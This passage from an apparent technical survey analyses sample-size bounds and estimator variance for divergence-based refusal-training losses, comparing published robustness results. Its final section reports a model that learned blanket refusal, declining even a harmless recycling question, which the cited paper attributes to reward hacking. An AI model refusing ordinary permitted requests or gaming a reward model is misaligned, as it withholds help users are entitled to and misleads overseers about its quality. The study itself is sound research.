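k^(−s/(2(s + d + 2))) + k^((d + 2)/(2(s + d + 2))) n^(−1/2),

where s is at most 1 and describes how regular the boundary is between the region where D+ is more likely and the region where D− is. With k = n, both terms equal n^(−s/(2(s + d + 2))). In the best case, s = 1, the exponent is 1/8 in one dimension, so halving the error takes 256 times the data. In ten dimensions the exponent is 1/26, and halving the error takes about 67 million times the data.

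The rate is slow because the ideal scoring function for total variation jumps from its lowest value to its highest wherever the ratio crosses 1, and a network with limited weights can only approximate a jump with a slope. Sreekumar and Goldfeld smooth the jump and then sharpen it as the network grows, which requires more samples with each added dimension. This is an upper bound for one kind of estimator, so it doesn't prove that total variation needs this many samples. But the theory gives no parametric guarantee for KTO, whose minimum loss is 1 − TV. It gives none for BCO either, because the paper doesn't cover Jensen-Shannon divergence.

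### What the theorems assume

The main bounds apply to distributions with bounded support, meaning all the data lie in a limited region such as a unit cube. Sreekumar and Goldfeld extend them to some distributions with thin tails, including Gaussians. Bounded support is probably the easiest condition to accept for a model's internal representations, because designers often normalise them.

The smoothness condition is much stronger. For the KL bound, it is enough for the logarithms of both densities to have d/2 (rounded down) + 3 bounded derivatives, which is 8 in ten dimensions and 2,051 in 4,096. Bounded log densities also keep the density ratio away from zero and infinity. Compliance and refusal data badly violate this limit on the ratio because their distributions barely overlap, and the number of examples needed can then grow exponentially with the divergence.

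The network in the theorems has one hidden layer, while language models have dozens. The theorems also describe the best network of a given size, which training may not find. An earlier version of the work, *Non-Asymptotic Performance Guarantees for Neural Estimation of f-Divergences* (Sreekumar, Zhang and Goldfeld, 2021), mentions this optimisation error in a footnote and leaves it for later.

*A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (Foss and Lamperski, 2025) gives an error guarantee that accounts for training. The algorithm sets the hidden layer's weights at random, freezes them, and trains only the output layer, so that gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. It uses each of T samples once, and with m neurons its error is of order m^(−1/2) + T^(−1/3). Halving the second term takes 8 times the data, compared with 4 times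 at a T^(−1/2) rate. With a constant of 1, reducing that term to 0.1 takes 1,000 samples instead of 100. Parts of the actual constant grow exponentially with a measure of the log ratio's roughness, which is usually unknown. The guarantee also applies to a much simpler network than any language model.

### How the count depends on dimension

Up to constants and logarithms, the estimation error for KL is d^(3/2) n^(−1/2). Setting this to 0.1 gives n = 100 × d³. The table also shows the number of neurons that would bring the approximation term to 0.1 and the number of derivatives in the smoothness condition.

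| Dimension d | Examples from each distribution | Neurons | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 12,500 | 500 | 5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 12.5 million | 5,000 | 28 |
| 4,096 | about 7 trillion | about 410,000 | 2,051 |

The last row matches Llama-3-8B, which represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. If all of those directions mattered for refusal, no team could collect enough data, but if only a few did, a few thousand examples might be enough. The number of directions that matter for telling harmful from safe prompts, called the effective dimension, changes the required sample size here by a factor of billions. The theorems don't provide this number, so it has to be measured on trained models.

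The team with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts may find it more useful to start from its sample size and work out what the formula allows. Even if all 2,000 pairs count towards n, an error of 0.1 is possible only up to an effective dimension of about 2.7. In ten dimensions the formula gives an error of about 0.7, which is most of the KL divergence in the three-response example. In 4,096 dimensions it gives an error of nearly 6,000, so it can't be used to predict how well the estimator would do.

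These figures should not be used as absolute counts in a data budget, because they leave out the constant C and are upper bounds for the worst case that the assumptions allow. They also depend on how tight a bound has been proved. The 2021 version of this work had a rate of n^(−1/4), which Sreekumar and Goldfeld later improved to n^(−1/2). With constants of 1, that reduces the sample size for an error of 0.1 in one dimension from 10,000 to 100, although no estimator became a hundred times as efficient.

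The experiments by Lu and colleagues are also evidence against the large sample sizes, since 1,000 harmful prompts were enough to make most responses to such prompts safe in their two larger models. The theory doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, which they used, and a safe response rate is not a divergence. Still, a bound requiring trillions of examples would not have helped predict that result.

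The formulas are more useful for scaling. Under the KL bound, halving the error takes 4 times the examples, and doubling the effective dimension takes 8 times. A team that has measured an error at one sample size can use a bound's exponent to project the error at another. The projection depends on the exponent being right and applies only to the error in the theorem. A false refusal rate might fall faster or slower than the error in the density ratio, or stop falling at some floor.

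### Structure that reduces the cost

The rates so far assume the ratio is equally smooth in every direction, which is pessimistic if it changes in only a few. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) uses deep, sparse networks to estimate the ratio of one density to an even mixture of both, and allows that ratio to be smoother in some directions than in others. The resulting rate is nearly optimal and depends on the smoothness of the ratio, but not directly on the dimension of the data.

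When smoothness varies by direction, the usual formula replaces d/α with the sum of all the 1/α_i, where α_i is the smoothness in direction i, so an effective dimension can replace the actual one. Suppose a representation has 4,096 directions, of which ten have smoothness 6 and the rest don't affect the ratio. The rest count as infinitely smooth and add nothing to the sum, which is therefore 10/6, and halving the error again takes about 12.7 times the data. The constant may still be larger, since the network has to find the ten directions.

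Waida and Kanamori (2026), in *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?*, study another kind of structure. They estimate the ratio of how often two items occur together to how often they would if they were independent. Each item has D dimensions and the ratio has smoothness 2β. In general, the squared error is of order n^(−2β/(2β + D)). If the ratio is a sum of finitely many products, each pairing a function of one item with a function of the other, it improves to n^(−4β/(4β + D)). With D = 10 and β = 6, halving the unsquared error takes 12.7 times the data in general and about 7.1 times with this structure.

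Refusal data may have this kind of structure. If all that mattered were whether the prompt is harmful and whether the response refuses, the tendency of a prompt and response to occur together would depend on only two yes-or-no labels, and one or two products would describe it. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it requires two items of the same kind and a density that is never close to zero.

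Even a favourable rate is little guide to accuracy where data are thin. In one example, Xu and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 1,000 draws from each of two one-dimensional normal distributions. The estimated plain density ratio could be far too low where the second distribution had almost no probability. They attribute the errors partly to such networks extrapolating linearly beyond the data.

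*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the largest error instead of the average one. Its deep network learns by logistic regression to distinguish one sample from another, much as BCO does with good and bad responses. The bound includes statistical error, approximation error, error in estimating the comparison distribution, and a separate term for extrapolation, which the theorem controls by assumption. For refusal, extrapolation covers kinds of prompts missing from the dataset, and no exponent predicts the size of that error.

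### Unequal samples

All these counts assume equal numbers of good and bad responses. If there are m good and n bad responses, Sreekumar and Goldfeld replace n^(−1/2) in their bounds with (1/m + 1/n)^(1/2).

| Good responses | Bad responses | (1/m + 1/n)^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1005 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.1000 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.0714 |
| 5,050 | 5,050 | 0.0199 |

The first and last rows both have 10,100 examples, but the bound is about five times as large in the first. The examples in the first row give about the same bound as 198 of each kind. Adding 990,000 bad responses to that row barely reduces the bound, while adding 100 good ones reduces it by 29%.

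The density ratio follows a similar rule. Holzmann and Meister show that its error depends on the smaller of the two samples, and that no estimator can avoid this. Even someone who knew D− exactly would have to learn D+ from the 100 good responses. With d = 10 and α = 6, changing the sample sizes from 100 and 10,000 to 5,050 each would reduce the error in the ratio by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5 for the divergence.

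Paired data such as DPO's always have m = n, so the rule matters mainly for KTO and BCO. Measured performance doesn't necessarily follow it. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed up to 90% of KTO's desirable examples, and it still matched DPO. Under the formula, removing 90% would make the error 2.3 times as large as with the full, balanced data. Their test used general preference data, where the remaining desirable examples may have been more than enough.

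The rule is about good and bad responses, and a team could easily misapply it to harmful and safe prompts. Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful prompts and 10,000 safe ones, each with a good and a bad response. Then m and n are both 10,100, and the formula gives a low value of 0.014, even though everything the model learns about when to refuse comes from the 100 harmful prompts. To see the shortage, the team would have to treat harmful prompts and safe prompts as the two distributions, which gives 0.1005, as in the first row of the table.

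## Why the cost can grow exponentially with the divergence

The number of examples a team needs depends on the constant C in the convergence rate, and for KL divergence C can grow exponentially with the divergence itself. This makes compliance-refusal data a bad case, because the divergence between compliances and refusals is large.

### Rare samples with most of the weight

The Donsker-Varadhan formula, which the KLDO loss uses, estimates the KL divergence as

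E_D+[T] − ln E_D−[e^T].

The best score T is ln R, so e^T is the density ratio R. The average of R over D− is always 1, but a few very large values can account for most of that average.

Suppose flat refusals in the three-response example have a probability of 0.001 under D−. Their density ratio is then 700, so they contribute 0.7 of the average, although they make up only one response in 1,000. If a team already knows the correct T and draws 1,000 responses from D−, its estimate depends almost entirely on how many flat refusals the sample contains. The true KL divergence is 4.27.

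| Flat refusals in the sample | Probability | Sample average of R | Estimated KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.4 | 3.4 |

In practice the team has to learn T from the same data, which makes the first row much worse. If the D− sample contains no flat refusals, raising T on them increases E_D+[T] without increasing the term estimated from D−, and the estimate grows without limit. *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) describes the same failure for two samples with no points in common, where the loss can fall towards minus infinity. The usual remedy is to stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving.

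### The ln N limit

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a lemma about outliers. If an event has a probability of at most 1/N, then N independent samples, with N at least 2, will all miss it with a probability of at least 1/4. Each sample misses the event with a probability of at least 1 − 1/N, so all of them miss it with a probability of at least (1 − 1/N)^N. That expression is 1/4 when N is 2, and it rises towards 1/e, about 0.37, as N grows.

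Now suppose that the scores T lie between 0 and some maximum F. The most impressive sample possible is one where every response from D+ scores F and every response from D− scores 0, which gives an estimate of F. But responses with a score of F might still occur under D− with a probability of 1/N, and the sample could easily have missed them. They would add e^F/N to the average of e^T, and the formula's true value would then be at most

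F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N.

The maximum score, F, cancels out of the value a cautious team could vouch for. With 1,000 samples and a maximum score of 50, the estimate could be 50, but the team could vouch for only 6.9, which is ln(1,000).

This argument is about one formula, but McAllester and Stratos prove that no other formula can do better. Their theorem covers every method that produces a lower bound on the KL divergence and is right with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair of distributions. Even if D+ is fully known and only D− has to be sampled, a bound computed from N samples exceeds ln N with probability at most 4δ.

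The proof uses a decoy distribution, which draws a response from D+ with probability 1/N and from D− otherwise. Every response is at least 1/N times as likely under the decoy as under D+, so the density ratio is at most N and the KL divergence from D+ to the decoy is at most ln N. By the lemma, N samples from the decoy have at least a 1/4 chance of all coming from its D− part, in which case they have the same distribution as N samples from D−. So if a method gave a lower bound above ln N with probability more than 4δ on N samples from D−, it would also do so with probability more than δ on N samples from the decoy, where the bound is false, and this would break the method's guarantee.

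In a refusal dataset, the decoy could be a labelling mistake. Suppose that one in every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts that annotators label as unaligned is actually a refusal. A set of 1,000 such responses could easily contain no mistakes, and nobody could then tell from it whether the divergence is infinite or at most 6.9.

A team can therefore certify at most 6.9 nats with 1,000 examples and 11.5 with 100,000 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Certifying 20 nats would take about 485 million examples. The divergence over full responses can easily exceed 20 nats because the log ratios of successive tokens add up. If each of the 50 tokens in a typical refusal is e times as likely under D+ as under D−, the total is 50 nats, which would take e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, examples to certify.

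N counts only the unaligned samples. The theorem already assumes full knowledge of D+, so collecting more refusals to harmful prompts can't raise the limit. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives a version with n samples from each distribution, and the limit is still ln n. In paired data, each pair supplies one unaligned response, so N is the number of pairs.

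The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every possible pair of distributions. It doesn't apply to a team that is willing to make an assumption about D− that rules out the decoy. The limit also doesn't affect Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation, which are bounded.

### Noise that remains with the right ratio

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, look at the variance of the estimate instead of what a team can guarantee. They suppose that training has gone perfectly and T is the true log ratio. What remains is to average R over n samples from D−. The variance of a single R is

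E_D−[R²] − 1 = E_D+[R] − 1,

by the same conversion as in the variational formula. The average of R over D+ is at least e to the power of the average of ln R, and the average of ln R over D+ is the KL divergence. The variance of the sample average is therefore at least (e^KL − 1)/n.

| KL divergence | Examples for a standard error of 0.1 | Examples for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 690 |
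| 2 | 640 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 14,700 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 8.8 million |
| 20 | 49 billion | 194 billion |

These figures are minimums. The exact variance is the chi-squared divergence divided by n, which can be much larger than the bound used here. In the example with a flat refusal probability of 0.001, the chi-squared divergence is about 489, while e^KL − 1 is about 70. A standard error of 0.1 would therefore take about 49,000 samples rather than the minimum of 7,000.

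The table also shows that exponential growth in the number of examples is compatible with the parametric rate of n^(−1/2). Across each row, halving the error takes four times as many examples, as the rate requires. Down each column, the constant grows exponentially. In Sreekumar and Goldfeld's guarantee for KL, the constant depends on the limit they set on the log densities. A statistician can fix that limit and correctly report a rate of n^(−1/2). But for a team whose log ratio might be 5 or 50, the constant matters far more than the exponent.

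Song and Ermon's set-up is slightly odd, because anyone who had the true ratio would know that its average over D− is 1 and wouldn't need to estimate it. They could average ln R over samples from D+, which is usually much less noisy. The theorem still matters because nobody has the true ratio. With a learned score T, e^T may not average to 1 over D−, so the estimator has to estimate that average, which takes many samples.

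An inaccurate learned score doesn't avoid the problem either. In *On the Effectiveness of Hybrid Mutual Information Estimation*, Federici, Ruhe and Forré (2023) prove a similar bound for any score T. The variance grows exponentially with the KL divergence between D− reweighted by e^T and D− itself. A score that hardly changes D− has low variance but misses most of the divergence. Their remedy is to start from a reference distribution closer to the target and estimate only the remaining gap by comparing samples. By the same logic, using half-refusals as the unaligned responses would give a lower-variance estimate than using full compliance, but of a smaller divergence.

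### An incorrect guarantee

The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network with the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Mutual information is a KL divergence between pairs of items as they really occur and the same items paired at random, so results about one carry over to the other. The MINE paper claimed to prove that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially, and for a while this theorem seemed to promise something much better than exponential growth.

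McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality in the appendix. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed to estimate the average of a quantity that stays within a known range, and that number grows with the square of the range. The proof used the range of the score T, but the quantity being averaged is e^T. If scores lie between −10 and 10, the range of T is 20 and its square is 400, while the range of e^T is about 22,000 and its square is about 485 million. With the error corrected, the sample size grows exponentially with the largest score.

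This matters when choosing a dataset size for KLDO, which uses the same formula. A few thousand examples would look sufficient under the original MINE theorem in cases where the corrected theorem requires billions.

### Small batches and clipping

Training adds a difficulty of its own, because it never uses the whole dataset at once. Each step uses a minibatch, perhaps 32 examples. In the Donsker-Varadhan formula, the gradient of the second term is a quotient,

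E_D−[e^T ∇T] / E_D−[e^T],

where ∇T is the gradient of the score. A minibatch replaces both averages with its own, and the average of many such quotients isn't the quotient of the true averages. The gradient is biased, and running more steps doesn't remove the bias.

In the running example, with 32 responses from D− and a flat refusal probability of 0.001, about 97% of batches contain no flat refusal and give an estimated KL divergence of about 5.5. Most of the rest contain one and give about 1.2. The average estimate over all batches is about 5.3, compared with a true value of 4.27.

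MINE, like KLDO, reduces the bias with a moving average, which effectively enlarges the batch but not the dataset. If none of the 1,000 unaligned responses is a refusal, a hundred passes over them won't add one.

Another option is the formula of Nguyen and colleagues from the last section. It has no logarithm outside the average, so its gradients are unbiased at any batch size. But its variance is at least (e^KL − 1)/n for a batch of n examples. At a KL divergence of 5 and a batch of 32, the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 2.1, and keeping it steady as the divergence grows would require batch sizes that grow as e^KL. InfoNCE, a popular estimator that trains a model to pick an item's true partner out of a batch, has low variance, but its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 3.5 nats for 32 examples.

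Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, clips the ratio in the second average only. It replaces any ratio above e^τ with e^τ and any ratio below e^(−τ) with e^(−τ), where the user chooses τ. With τ at 5, the flat refusal's ratio falls from 700 to about 148. With 10,000 samples from D−, the standard error due to the second term drops from about 0.22 to 0.10. But the estimate settles at about 5.1 instead of 4.3, and more data won't correct this error. In tests on 20-dimensional data, SMILE's variance was nearly a hundred times smaller than the unclipped estimator's, and its bias was similar. SMILE's estimate is no longer a lower bound, so a high value doesn't contradict the ln N limit.

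### Estimates in high dimensions

McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on 128-dimensional normal variables whose mutual information they could calculate. Each training step used 128 samples, and ln 128 is 4.85. They tuned every estimator using the true value, so their results are close to best cases.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
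| Donsker-Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

The InfoNCE estimate reaches its maximum possible value. The Donsker-Varadhan and MINE estimates exceed ln 128, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem limits only what a method can guarantee. But both estimators were highly unstable, and the results in the table are better than these methods usually produce.

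The method in the last row fits ordinary probability models to the data and subtracts one cross-entropy from another. Cross-entropy is the loss in supervised fine-tuning, and a sample estimates it well because the error grows linearly, not exponentially, with the largest possible loss. If the loss on a response can't exceed 100 nats, 10,000 examples give the average to within 1.4 nats with 95% confidence. But each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, so their difference could be too high or too low. A team could adapt the method to refusal by fitting one language model to the good responses and another to the bad ones, then averaging the difference in their log probabilities over held-out good responses. The result would be plausible but would come with no guarantee.

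Song and Ermon tested whether estimators behave sensibly by giving them two independent images instead of one, which should double the mutual information. When the true value was large, the estimates from methods that learn a ratio hardly changed.

In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found that estimators which learn a ratio stay accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true divergence is small. When it is large, more data barely helps. Averaged over their test distributions, the error of one InfoNCE network fell from 3.07 nats with 100 samples to 1.20 with 1,000, but only to 1.07 with 10,000. No type of estimator was best in every setting. Those built on diffusion models could produce much higher estimates, but they did worst with small samples, where they tended to overestimate.

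Foresti and colleagues also give a simple example of why the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the divergence. We draw a number at random between 0 and 1 and record which of k equal intervals it falls in. The number and its interval share ln k nats of information. Seeing every interval at least once takes at least k samples, and k is e raised to the power of that information.

The dimension of the raw data seems to matter less than the dimension of the relationship between the two variables. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) embedded a relationship between 10 underlying variables in 500-dimensional data. The true mutual information was 4 bits (about 2.8 nats), and 256 samples were enough to estimate it accurately. When the relationship involved all 500 dimensions, about 100,000 samples weren't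 enough to estimate the same 4 bits accurately. The network used for the estimate also has to be flexible enough to represent the relationship.

Compressing the data first can make estimation much easier. Foresti and colleagues' ratio-based estimators failed on raw colour photographs, but were accurate to within 0.05 nats on compact representations that a trained network produced from the same pictures. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that estimates built on a frozen, pretrained image network settled quickly, while estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples. A language model about to learn refusal is also pretrained, so the pretrained image network is probably the closer comparison, although neither paper tests language models on refusal data.

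A team can check whether its own estimate is reliable using a method from Abdelaleem and colleagues. They split the data at random into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on each part. If the averages lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of parts, they extend the line back to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data. If the line bends, they report that the estimate has failed. The check worked on handwritten digits, giving 3.13 ± 0.12 bits where the true value was about 3.3. It can't correct an estimator that has reached its upper limit. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7, the base-2 logarithm of its batch size.

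### Errors in the density ratio

Training depends on the density ratio more than on the divergence, so it would be useful to know whether the ratio has the same problem. Kitazawa's answer depends on how you measure the error. Suppose the error is the p-th root of the average of |error|^p over D−, so that p = 1 is the mean absolute error and p = 2 is the root mean square. For smooth estimators in d dimensions, the main term of Kitazawa's lower bound is proportional to

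N^(−1/d) × e^((p − 1)KL/p).

With p = 1 the exponential disappears. With p = 2, raising the KL divergence from 2 to 10 multiplies this term by about 55, and offsetting that increase in five dimensions would take 485 million times the data. The bound applies to all the usual f-divergence losses, so switching losses doesn't avoid the exponential growth. The bound also subtracts a second term that grows with how steeply the estimator is allowed to change, so it may be vacuous for a very flexible network. In Kitazawa's experiments on five-dimensional data, with KL divergences from 1 to 14, the mean absolute error rose mildly while the errors for p = 2 and p = 3 rose steeply, as predicted.

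An estimator that sets the ratio to zero everywhere has a mean absolute error of exactly 1 whatever the divergence, because R averages to 1 over D−. But its root mean square error is at least e^(KL/2), because squaring gives nearly all the weight to a few very large ratios. So most of the exponential growth comes from estimating the size of those few ratios imprecisely.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the gap between two very different distributions a density chasm, and they find that estimates generally fail once the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. Their simplest example compares two normal distributions with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. The model has the right form and one unknown parameter, which is fitted by exhaustive search, so sampling is the only source of error. With 10,000 samples the estimate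 is still far off. The KL divergence is only about 13 nats, but that exceeds ln 10,000, which is 9.2. Over the range they plot, multiplying the sample size by a fixed factor reduces the error by only a fixed amount.

One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. A ratio of e^20, about 485 million, might become four ratios of e^5, each about 148, which are far easier to learn. The method accurately estimated mutual information above 30 nats. It also works on discrete data, where an intermediate item can take some of its parts from one distribution and the rest from the other. For refusal, the chain might run from a flat refusal through vague and partial answers to full instructions. However, someone would have to write or generate the intermediate steps, and spliced text may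 not resemble anything a model would produce.

### The size of the divergence and the right response

Rhodes and colleagues point out that a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate across a density chasm while estimating the ratio poorly. For refusal training, only the accuracy matters. Suppose a refusal to some harmful prompt is either 1,000 or 10^20 times as likely under D+ as under D−. No realistic dataset could distinguish the two cases, but the model should refuse in both. The ideal BCO classifier would give the refusal a 99.9% probability of being a good response in the first case and practically 100% in the second, so the loss hardly depends on which is true.

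The theorems limit what anyone can know about the size of the divergence, so the table of sample sizes is not a data budget for refusal. They don't limit how quickly a model can learn which response is right. That task is closer to classification, and it usually gets easier as the distributions move apart. In the model that Abdelaleem and colleagues analyse, the number of samples needed to detect any relationship is proportional to the square of the hidden dimension divided by the mutual information. Detection therefore takes fewer samples as the mutual information grows, while measuring the mutual information takes more.

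The theorems rule out some uses of the training loss. A KLDO loss of −30 on 1,000 pairs isn't evidence that the divergence is 30, or even that it is more than ln 1,000, which is about 6.9. If the estimates for two datasets are both above ln N, they can't be used to rank the datasets. We should be equally suspicious of the size of an implicit reward when the unaligned data contain nothing similar to the response.

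The outlier lemma, however, applies directly to the prompts. If one harmful request in 1,000 concerns a particular poison, a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests could easily include none about that poison.

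## Choosing a loss when data are limited

A team with a fixed number of examples can still choose its loss, and estimation theory suggests that the choice should matter. But one argument from the theory favours divergences that respond strongly to large density ratios, while another favours divergences that hardly respond to them.

### Sensitivity and variance

Haldar and colleagues (2025) argue for a divergence that stays sensitive to large gaps between good and bad responses, because one that has flattened out provides little training signal to separate them further. They rank DPO as the least sensitive, then KTO (total variation), then BCO (Jensen-Shannon) and KLDO (KL), which are roughly equal. They conclude that KL suits safety training best. The same reasoning should favour chi-squared even more, since it squares the density ratio.

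The variance argument from the last section supports the opposite conclusion. In the earlier three-response example, flat refusals have a probability of 0.001 under D−. Suppose a team already knows the ideal score for each divergence and draws 1,000 unaligned responses. The sample may contain zero, one or two flat refusals. The table shows each case, with everything else held at its true value.

| Divergence | True value | No flat refusals (37% of samples) | One (37%) | Two (18%) |
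|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 489 | 979 | 489 | −1 |
| KL | 4.27 | 4.97 | 4.27 | 3.57 |
| Reverse KL | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total variation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A single extra response changes the chi-squared estimate by 490 and the Jensen-Shannon estimate by about 0.003. This argument suggests that a team with little data should choose Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger over chi-squared or KL. Total variation is just as stable once the scores are known, but the guarantees for learning those scores become very weak in high dimensions.

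Reverse KL, which is KL with the two distributions swapped, looks steady in this example only because the rare response is rare under D−. Its exponential term is an average over the aligned responses, so it would have the same problem as KL if D+ almost never produced full instructions. Compliance-refusal data have responses that are rare under each distribution, so the variance argument also applies to reverse KL.

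### Four losses on five models

In the 2025 experiments, KLDO had the best average rank over five models, at 1.4, with BCO at 1.6 and DPO last at 3.8. The rank totals for KLDO and BCO were 7 and 8, so BCO would have come first if the two had swapped places on one model where KLDO led.

The detailed results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model are similarly close at the top.

| Loss | AdvBench attack success | SALAD-Bench attack success | Overall robustness |
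|---|---|---|---|
| KLDO | 0.19% | 49.8% | 92.0 |
| BCO | 0.58% | 45.4% | 76.0 |
| KTO | 0.96% | 56.9% | 41.8 |
| DPO | 4.62% | 59.1% | 5.6 |

On AdvBench's 520 prompts, these rates correspond to one harmful response for KLDO, three for BCO, five for KTO and 24 for DPO. BCO did better than KLDO on SALAD-Bench, which is much harder for all four. The overall score must be relative to the other methods, because DPO scores only 5.6 even though its model avoided harmful responses to 95% of AdvBench prompts. The overall score also makes KLDO's lead over BCO look larger than the attack results do.

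Training the same Qwen model on ordinary preference data instead of compliance-refusal data lowered its overall score from 92 to 61. That drop is about twice the gap between KLDO and BCO, but much smaller than the gap between KLDO and DPO.

### Six divergences on the same data

For *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same compliance-refusal dataset, using one FDO loss for each of six divergences as well as BCO, KTO and DPO. Their average robustness score has four parts:

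- resistance to AdvBench prompts strengthened by GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt
- resistance to SALAD-Bench
- accuracy at classifying hateful statements in a test called ToxiGen
- the distance between the model's internal clusters of safe and harmful prompts

Cluster distance isn't behaviour, so the table also gives the average of the other three parts.

| Loss | 7B, all four parts | 7B, behaviour only | 1.5B, all four parts | 1.5B, behaviour only |
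|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 84.0 | 80.2 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Reverse KL | 80.6 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Total variation | 69.3 | 68.9 | 57.4 | 59.5 |
| Hellinger | 65.2 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 72.9 |
| BCO | 59.0 | 65.6 | 55.9 | 61.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 57.8 | 62.8 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| KL | 53.7 | 59.1 | 47.3 | 43.9 |
| KTO | 46.3 | 54.2 | 37.3 | 43.8 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 43.0 | 27.6 | 33.2 |

KL comes last among the six FDO losses at both model sizes, as the variance argument predicts. But chi-squared, which should be the noisiest, comes first at 7B on the full score, and reverse KL is first or second in every column. Sensitivity doesn't explain the order either, because it would put KL near the top. The order also changes with model size. On the full score, chi-squared falls from first to fourth in the smaller model, while Hellinger rises from fourth to second.

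The paper reports one score for each loss and model size, with no measure of variation between runs. Comparing losses that estimate the same divergence gives a rough idea of which gaps to take seriously. BCO is the Jensen-Shannon loss plus an offset, and their behaviour scores are within 3 points of each other at both sizes. KTO is in theory the total variation loss plus a reference point and a change of scale, yet it scores about 15 points lower. This gap is wider than the one between total variation and Jensen-Shannon, so a detail of the loss can matter more than the divergence it estimates.

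The two papers also report different attack success on SALAD-Bench for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The difference is about 3 points for DPO, 8 for KTO and 10 for BCO.

### Why KL did well once and badly once

KLDO came first in 2025, and the KL loss came last of the FDO losses in 2026, although both estimate the same divergence. KLDO uses the Donsker-Varadhan formula, while the 2026 loss has no logarithm outside the average:

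L = −E_D+[r] + E_D−[e^(r − 1)].

The difference may come from the gradients of the two losses. When training starts, every reward r is zero, so the 2026 loss raises the reward of each aligned response with a weight of 1 and lowers the reward of each unaligned response with a weight of e^(−1), or about 0.37. Once an unaligned response's reward falls to −2, its weight is only about 0.05. In KLDO, the logarithm divides each of these weights by their average, so the average weight on unaligned responses stays at 1 however far their rewards fall.

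Reverse KL fits this explanation well, since its weight on an unaligned response is 1 throughout training. The chi-squared weight starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero at a reward of −2. With β at 0.1, as in these experiments, a response with that reward is already about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model. If this explanation is right, the 2026 KL loss did badly because it hardly discouraged harmful answers, and the noise in its estimates mattered little. The explanation doesn't account for the order of the other losses, and neither paper tests it.

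Using the same β for every loss also complicates the comparison. For a response with a density ratio of 7, the ideal reward is 12 under chi-squared, 1.9 under Jensen-Shannon and 1.0 under Hellinger. Chi-squared therefore trains the model toward a much larger change, as Jensen-Shannon would with a smaller β. Part of its success at 7B may come from this stronger training, and a team could get the same effect from another loss by tuning β.

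Neither paper reports results for different numbers of training examples. They can show which loss scored best on one dataset, but measuring a convergence rate would take several dataset sizes. The variance argument could still be correct for much smaller datasets.

Neither comparison measures false refusals either. A loss that made the model refuse more of everything would raise its resistance to attacks, and the table wouldn't show the added false refusals. *f-GRPO and Beyond* also tests general ability, with questions on knowledge, instruction-following and reasoning, and the six FDO losses at 7B average between 47.1 and 48.8. These scores make wholesale refusal unlikely, but few of the questions resemble a harmful request, so a model could do well on them and still refuse borderline prompts.

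### A learned reward and blanket refusal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no labelled responses. The model writes several responses to each prompt (four in these experiments), a reward function scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Refusal has no final answer to check, as a mathematics problem does, so Haldar and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

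The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO gave a stock refusal to a request for fake credit card numbers. It also refused to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, saying it could not support anything that "violates human rights". The paper calls this blanket refusal and attributes it to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are good.

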